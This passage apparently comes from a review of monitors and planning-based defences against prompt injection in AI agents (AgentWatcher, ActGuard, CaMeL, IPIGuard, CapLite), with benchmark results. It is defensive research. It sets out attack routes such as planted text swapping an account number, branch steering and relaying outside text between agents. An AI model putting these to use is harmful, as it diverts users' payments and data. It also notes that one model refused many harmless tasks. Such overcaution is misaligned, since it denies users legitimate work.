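If one run in a thousand is hijacked, a monitor needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% or lower for at least half its alarms to be real. AgentDojo has 97 harmless tasks, far too few to establish a rate that low. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a true rate of up to 3.0%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent harmless runs with no false alarms.

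Axelsson imagined a small site that each day logged a million records and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with perfect detection, a false alarm on one record in 100,000 would make a third of alarms false. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson took studies of operators in power stations and paper mills to suggest that most people would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

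Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that false alarm rates had fallen by a factor of ten at best in the two decades since Axelsson's paper, while the volume of data had grown by more. If a detector with a typical false alarm rate checked every packet entering a large network, reviewing the alarms would take about 37,000 analysts on each shift. An agent monitor that judges whole runs has far fewer events to assess, though one that judges each tool call can be wrong several times per run.

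Evaluations of agent monitors mostly hide the problem, because attacks are common in the test data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and that none varied that share. In their own tests, a detector trained on tool use and behaviour had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% only 7.6% of its alarms were real. Changing only the proportion of deliberately difficult harmless runs moved that figure between 3.9% and 11.7%.

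Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that comes closer to checking authorisation. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and the model judges whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. AlignmentCheck separated hijacked from harmless AgentDojo runs well, with an AUC of 0.930. But with an open model as the judge and the released alarm rule, only 9.6% of alarms would be real at a 2% attack rate, so this kind of monitor still needs a very low false positive rate.

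Text detectors also produce a larger share of false alarms when attacks are rarer. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89.3% of one classifier's alarms were real when one input in ten was an injection, but only 7.0% were real when one in a thousand was.

False positive rates can also jump when a test includes ordinary work. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports on a detector meant to catch attacks that plant text in an agent's long-term memory. The detector flagged 41.2% of 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, because it raised an alarm whenever the agent consulted its memory before sending a message. The agents had been asked to do this when drafting a status email, so the influence it detected was legitimate.

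False positives are easier to tolerate in monitors that repair the context, such as CausalArmor and AgentSentry, than in those that end the run or send each alarm to a person.

### AgentWatcher's rules

Two other designs use influence to find the relevant text, then ask a language model whether that text is an attack. Ahad and colleagues recommend a similar role for influence, as evidence rather than the verdict.

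*AgentWatcher*, from April 2026, locates text through attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that control how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Let A(i) be the average attention that the words of the proposed action pay to token i of the outside content, across every layer of the model. The system slides a short window of w tokens along the content and scores each position:

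S(i) = (A(i) + A(i+1) + … + A(i+w−1)) / w

It keeps the highest-scoring windows and some surrounding text, so that an instruction is less likely to be cut in half. A monitor model then reads these passages with the user's request, the proposed action and a list of rules. One rule counts text as an injection if it gives the agent instructions that take control away from the original task. Another exempts harmless instructions that the task needs. An operator can also add rules that make a delegation explicit, which a dependence score cannot do. For example, a rule can allow instructions in Alice's email when the user asked the agent to read it.

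AgentWatcher reduced attack success in static tests on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, it cut attack success from 22% to 1% for one attack phrasing and to zero for another, while benign utility fell only from 73% to 71%. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, attack success fell from 31% to 2% with no loss of utility.

Ahad and colleagues tested AgentWatcher on their matched cases. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and only 4 of 24 authorised ones, separating the two much better than any threshold did. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions. The conflicting text may well have met the rules' definition of an injection, but the verdict then applied to the text and no longer distinguished a payment to Mallory from one to Alice.

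In a separate test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to zero, but it also reduced utility from 60% to 28%. The drop in utility was far larger than on AgentDojo's harmless tasks. This may be partly because the tested version responded to an alarm by cancelling the pending calls and deleting earlier tool results, which the agent might still have needed.

### ActGuard's evidence check

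*ActGuard*, from September 2026, removes less. Its forecast of plausible next tools decides how it searches for evidence. If the agent proposes a tool outside the forecast, ActGuard looks for a passage that pushed the agent away from the expected tool. Let f be the proposed tool, g the most likely tool in the forecast and C everything the agent has read. For each passage s, leaving out an adjustment for the length of tool names, the score is

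Δ(s) = log [P(f | C) / P(f | C without s)] − log [P(g | C) / P(g | C without s)]

Suppose the agent was forecast to write a summary but proposes a payment. If removing passage s lowers the probability of the payment from 0.8 to 0.1 and raises that of the summary from 0.1 to 0.7, the score is 2.1 + 1.9 = 4.0. Any passage that scores above zero goes to a verifier, another language model.

If the proposed tool was in the forecast, ActGuard instead searches for passages that resemble the call's arguments. For a payment to Mallory, the search should find the text containing Mallory's account number. For a payment to Alice, it should find her contact record, which the verifier can approve no matter how strongly the record influenced the payment. The verifier masks only the passages it classifies as injections. The agent then chooses again, and ActGuard checks the new action.

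The main test used AgentDyn, with 60 harmless tasks and 560 attack cases for each agent.

| Agent's model | ActGuard | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Off | 51.07% | 46.67% | 35.36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | On | 2.14% | 48.33% | 47.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 14.11% | 5.00% | 7.68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 2.32% | 26.67% | 26.07% |
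| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 5.36% | 70.00% | 67.68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 0% | 60.00% | 57.50% |

With GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard stopped nearly all attacks without reducing the harmless work the agent completed. On the same benchmark, MELON had left a GPT-4o agent able to finish only 7 of 60 tasks. But DeepSeek, the most capable of the three agents tested with ActGuard, completed 36 harmless tasks with it and 42 without. Gemini's fivefold gain probably has little to do with security, since it finished only three tasks undefended and an unrelated text filter raised its score just as much. ActGuard's required output format may simply have helped Gemini keep working.

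On AgentDyn's everyday-assistant tasks, removing the argument check raised attack success from 3.0% to 24.5%, while removing the influence score instead raised it only to 8.5%. Most of the protection against altered arguments therefore came from the argument check, which traces a value back to its source and judges the content there.

The quality of that judgement affects how many user tasks the agent completes. With GPT-5-mini as the verifier, 87.5% of the passages it classed as injections were injections, and the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 47.50% of user tasks under attack. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the figures were 69.0% and 23.96%. Both precision figures come from a benchmark with many injections and would fall in ordinary use, where injections are rarer, for the reason Axelsson gave. The checks also roughly doubled the average task time, from 53.5 to 105.7 seconds.

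Two attacks aimed at parts of ActGuard's design did not raise attack success, but both followed a fixed pattern, so neither tested an attacker who keeps revising the attack. The verifier's written instructions also cover the December bill, because their examples of harmless text include a payment instruction in a bill that the user asked the agent to pay. ActGuard should therefore allow payment of a genuine bill, which MELON would block, but it would probably also allow payment of a bill in which an attacker had changed only the account number.

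## Limiting what an agent may do, 2025 to 2026

ActGuard, like earlier monitors, checks an action after the agent has read outside content. Other defences set limits on the agent's actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written. They block any payment outside those limits, so they don't need to determine why the agent proposed it.

### CaMeL's plan and labels

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") appeared in 2025. Its lead author, Edoardo Debenedetti, had also led the work on AgentDojo. CaMeL splits the agent's job between two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together:

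1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. It never reads what the tools return.
2. The interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores each result in a variable.
3. When the plan needs a fact from outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and returns only a value.
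4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code inspects the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

For the transfer to Alice, the plan might be:

```
record = find_contact("Alice")
account = quarantined_model("account number", record)
send_money(account, 50)
```

Text planted in the record can reach the quarantined model. It can't add a line to the program, but it can change the value of `account`, and the third line would then send the money to Mallory. CaMeL uses labels to deal with this. In a worked example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model extracts an email address from untrusted text, and the address stays marked as untrusted wherever the program uses it.

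Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the general rule for labels. If the agent derives z from x and y, then

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ gives the least restrictive label that respects both inputs. One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted. For privacy labels, the permitted readers are those who may read both inputs. If Alice and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of the two.

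The next table applies these rules to the running examples, assuming a policy that treats the contact record as untrusted and requires a trusted account number.

| Case | Fixed plan only | Fixed plan and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text asks for an extra payment to Mallory | No such call in the plan | No such call in the plan |
| Planted text replaces Alice's account number with Mallory's | Mallory gets the money | Payment blocked or sent to the user |
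| The record is genuine | Alice gets the money | Payment blocked or sent to the user |

The last two rows get the same result under labels because a label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct.

The plan defines a new set of accepted traces, which Wagner and Soto call A, for each request. Wagner and Dean had also derived A from a program's code, but a mail server's code has to handle every message it might receive. CaMeL's program handles only one request, so A is much smaller.

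A plan written as code can also be checked with the kind of search that Giffin and colleagues ran on intrusion detectors. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite-state machine, and a model checker looks for any path that breaks a rule, such as one where the recipient of a payment comes from untrusted text. If it finds one, the planner receives the path and tries again. CaMeLoT assumes each loop can run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

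### IPIGuard's looser plan

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fixes less in advance. The agent's model first draws a graph of the planned tool calls, with an arrow from each call to any later call that uses its result, and marks the arguments that are still unknown. For Alice, the graph would be a lookup followed by a payment with an unknown account number. The agent then works through the graph in order and fills in the missing arguments.

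Unlike CaMeL's planner, IPIGuard's agent reads the tool results as it goes. It may add calls to read-only tools, but not calls that change anything, such as a second payment. That restriction doesn't stop an attacker from altering a payment that is already in the graph. IPIGuard therefore prompts the model to put any instruction it finds into a separate call, which the system only simulates. The model can then fill in the user's payment as if it had already dealt with the instruction.

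An and colleagues tested these additions with GPT-4o-mini and AgentDojo's "important message" attack, which succeeded in 27.19% of cases with no defence. The graph alone cut that to 3.18%, but benign utility was only 52.58%. Adding free reads and pretended calls lowered attack success to 0.64% and raised benign utility to 69.07%.

Fetching a web page can leak private data, because the agent sends the requested address to whoever runs the site, and the address can contain that data. IPIGuard nevertheless treats extra reads as harmless, on the grounds that reading changes nothing. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested eight open models against attacks meant to make an agent fetch an attacker's address. The attacks succeeded in 85 of 168 cases with no defence, 69 with IPIGuard and none with CaMeL.

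### What the limits cost

He et al. ran both systems on Gemini 2.5 Flash alongside AttriGuard. The attack figures are averages over four fixed phrasings, and the times come from runs using one of those phrasings. The task counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Tasks completed, of 92 | Utility under attack | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
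| None | 16.89% | 57.61% | 53 | 42.72% | 11 seconds |
| CaMeL | 0% | 38.04% | 35 | 42.52% | 165 seconds |
| IPIGuard | 3.43% | 73.91% | 68 | 66.61% | 103 seconds |

CaMeL lost a third of the harmless tasks, but under attack it did as well as the undefended agent, because the attacks often diverted the undefended agent from its work. The loss on harmless tasks may be an underestimate, because He and colleagues had removed four tasks that involve full delegation, which is outside AttriGuard's scope. Such tasks are especially hard for an agent that follows a fixed plan.

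IPIGuard's gain over the undefended agent probably has little to do with security, because Gemini often stopped to ask the user for the current time and IPIGuard's graph kept it working. With Llama-3.3-70B, IPIGuard completed slightly fewer harmless tasks than the undefended agent.

A zero attack success rate in a static test is weak evidence for a strict design, since simpler defences can achieve it too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes two filters, one on what the agent sends to its tools and one on what comes back. They achieved either zero or the lowest attack success rate on four public benchmarks, but the paper also found faulty success measures and software bugs in those benchmarks. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that planted text cannot reach the planner, however an attacker words it.

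Fixed plans have smaller drawbacks with some newer models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) ran CaMeL in systems where one agent assigns work to others. They tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents.

| Model | AssetOpsBench, no defence | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | Adapted AgentDojo, no defence | Adapted AgentDojo, CaMeL | Attack success with no defence |
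|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% |

Fable 5's scores on the adapted AgentDojo are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. Without the refusals, CaMeL reduced Fable 5's score from 91.1% to 84.4%.

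Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's data policies, so these figures reflect only the effect of the fixed plan. Labels can have a much larger effect. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured the effects of the plan and the labels separately in a system that also plans before reading. Adding label checks cut benign utility on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many ordinary tasks require the agent to act on outside data. The configuration with the highest utility would therefore let an altered account number through.

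In Xu and colleagues' tests on 15 open models, most of them small, CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks. But the models often wrote programs that wouldn't run, up to 68% of the time for one model, and benign utility averaged 24.9%, compared with 59.4% without a defence.

In CapLite, their own design, the model lists the actions it will take before reading anything. Instead of relying on the model to write security rules, CapLite uses ordinary code, which allows an action only if details such as the recipient and amount appear in the user's request. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 attempts, and CapLite used less than a fifth of CaMeL's tokens, but benign utility was still only 28.1%. The transfer to Alice would trigger a request for confirmation because her account number isn't in the user's request. Nobody answered such requests in the tests, so those tasks counted as failures.

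### What a fixed plan leaves open

An attack that changes only a value inside a planned call is the purest form of mimicry, because the agent still uses exactly the tools the user's task requires, in the same order. A limit on calls can't detect it, and labels catch it only by treating honest values from the same source as equally suspect. These limits also don't cover harm done through the agent's text. For example, CapLite doesn't defend against the AgentDojo attack whose only goal is to put a sentence in the final answer.

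Plans with branches give an attacker more options. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to prepare for everything that might appear there. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

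Each branch gives A another path. Foerster and colleagues showed that a misleading screen element could send the agent down a branch that was already in the plan but served the attacker. They call this "branch steering". Policies on arguments are little help here, because the same click might close a notice or open a malicious site.

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If the user asks for everything on a to-do list to be done, the planner has to choose tools before the agent has read the list. An and colleagues argue that users shouldn't give such instructions. That is sound security advice, but it rules out work that people want agents to do. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that even on less open-ended tasks, most of CaMeL's failures came from plans made before the agent had seen the data.

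They also found that the protection can fail when agents instruct one another. One agent may copy outside text into its instructions to a second agent, which then treats the text as a trusted request. Every attack that got past CaMeL in their tests worked this way. These attacks succeeded at rates of 0.5% with GPT-4.1 and 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Passing outside data through a separate channel stopped all of these attacks, but further reduced benign utility for most models.

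### Sandboxes and control-flow integrity

Security engineers have long placed similar limits on ordinary programs. A sandbox restricts which files, network connections and system calls a program can use. Control-flow integrity, which Martín Abadi and colleagues formalised in 2005, keeps a program on execution paths that a policy allows. Peters-Gill and colleagues apply the term "control-flow integrity" to agents whose tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on trusted information.

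AgentDojo's tool filter is the nearest thing to a sandbox for agents. Before the agent reads any outside content, a model chooses the tools the request needs, and the agent loses access to the rest. In An and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, the filter cut average attack success from 13.16% to 2.06% with almost no loss of utility under attack. It was weakest in Banking, where 11.11% of "important message" attacks still succeeded. When a user asks to pay a bill, the filter must leave the payment tool available, and an attacker can then use it too.

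Wagner and Soto's attack required an intruder to choose a program's system calls, and control-flow integrity makes that harder. It would not have stopped most of the 1996 attacks, because they used the program's own code to do the damage. Altering an account number in a CaMeL plan works in much the same way, because the damage is done through the plan's own steps.

Both techniques are now common. Chrome runs web pages in sandboxed processes, and Windows includes a form of control-flow integrity called Control Flow Guard. Behavioural detection is still useful, and researchers were still developing detectors for whole machines in 2023. It is hard to measure how much each approach contributes to security, because an attack that a sandbox prevents may leave nothing for a detector to record.

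### Adding human confirmation

Agent developers already combine limits with confirmation. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, report that GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor can run read-only tools without approval but asks the user to approve other calls. They say that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent also ask for confirmation before consequential actions.

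They consider the usual comparison unfair because of this, since it compares a restricted agent that can't ask for permission with an undefended one that acts as though the user had approved everything. They instead counted how many approvals each design would need on harmless AgentDojo tasks. The table gives the results with o3-mini. The figure of 17 is calculated from the published ratio.

| Design | Approvals requested on completed tasks | Tasks completed without approval |
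|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels, with approval only when a check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted data from the planner | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, whose planner also knows the policies | About 17 | 59.1% |

Labels can therefore save users work as well as block attacks. However, this test included no attacks, so every request was a false alarm. At the test's rate of 17 requests in 97 tasks, if one task in a thousand were attacked, the user would answer roughly 170 harmless requests for each one caused by an attack. Kolluri and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, but they assume in their security claim that the user would review and stop a harmful call.

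Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of content rather than approve each action based on it. An email that lists ten tasks then needs one confirmation instead of ten. This works well when all the tasks are legitimate, but if an attacker has added an eleventh, a user who endorses the email without reading it closely approves that one too.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, try to reduce how often a blocked call leaves an agent unable to continue. When a label check blocks a call, their system looks for a permitted way forward, such as approval for that exact call or a trusted tool that cleans the data. It can also read risky content in a temporary branch that returns only an answer from a fixed set. An attacker may still influence which answer the branch returns, but can't use it to send new instructions. Agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks,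 and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. One of the two benchmarks was the team's own, and these results don't show how the system would perform on AgentDojo.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends layered defences that give the agent only the access it needs, track data with labels, and require human authorisation where strict labels would block legitimate work. Such a system can still include a monitor, sometimes with a simpler job. In the design that *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses, a monitor allows only the calls in a plan made before the agent read any untrusted content. This monitor doesn't learn a profile or compare the run with a second one, but it can't check whether a planned payment contains the right account number.
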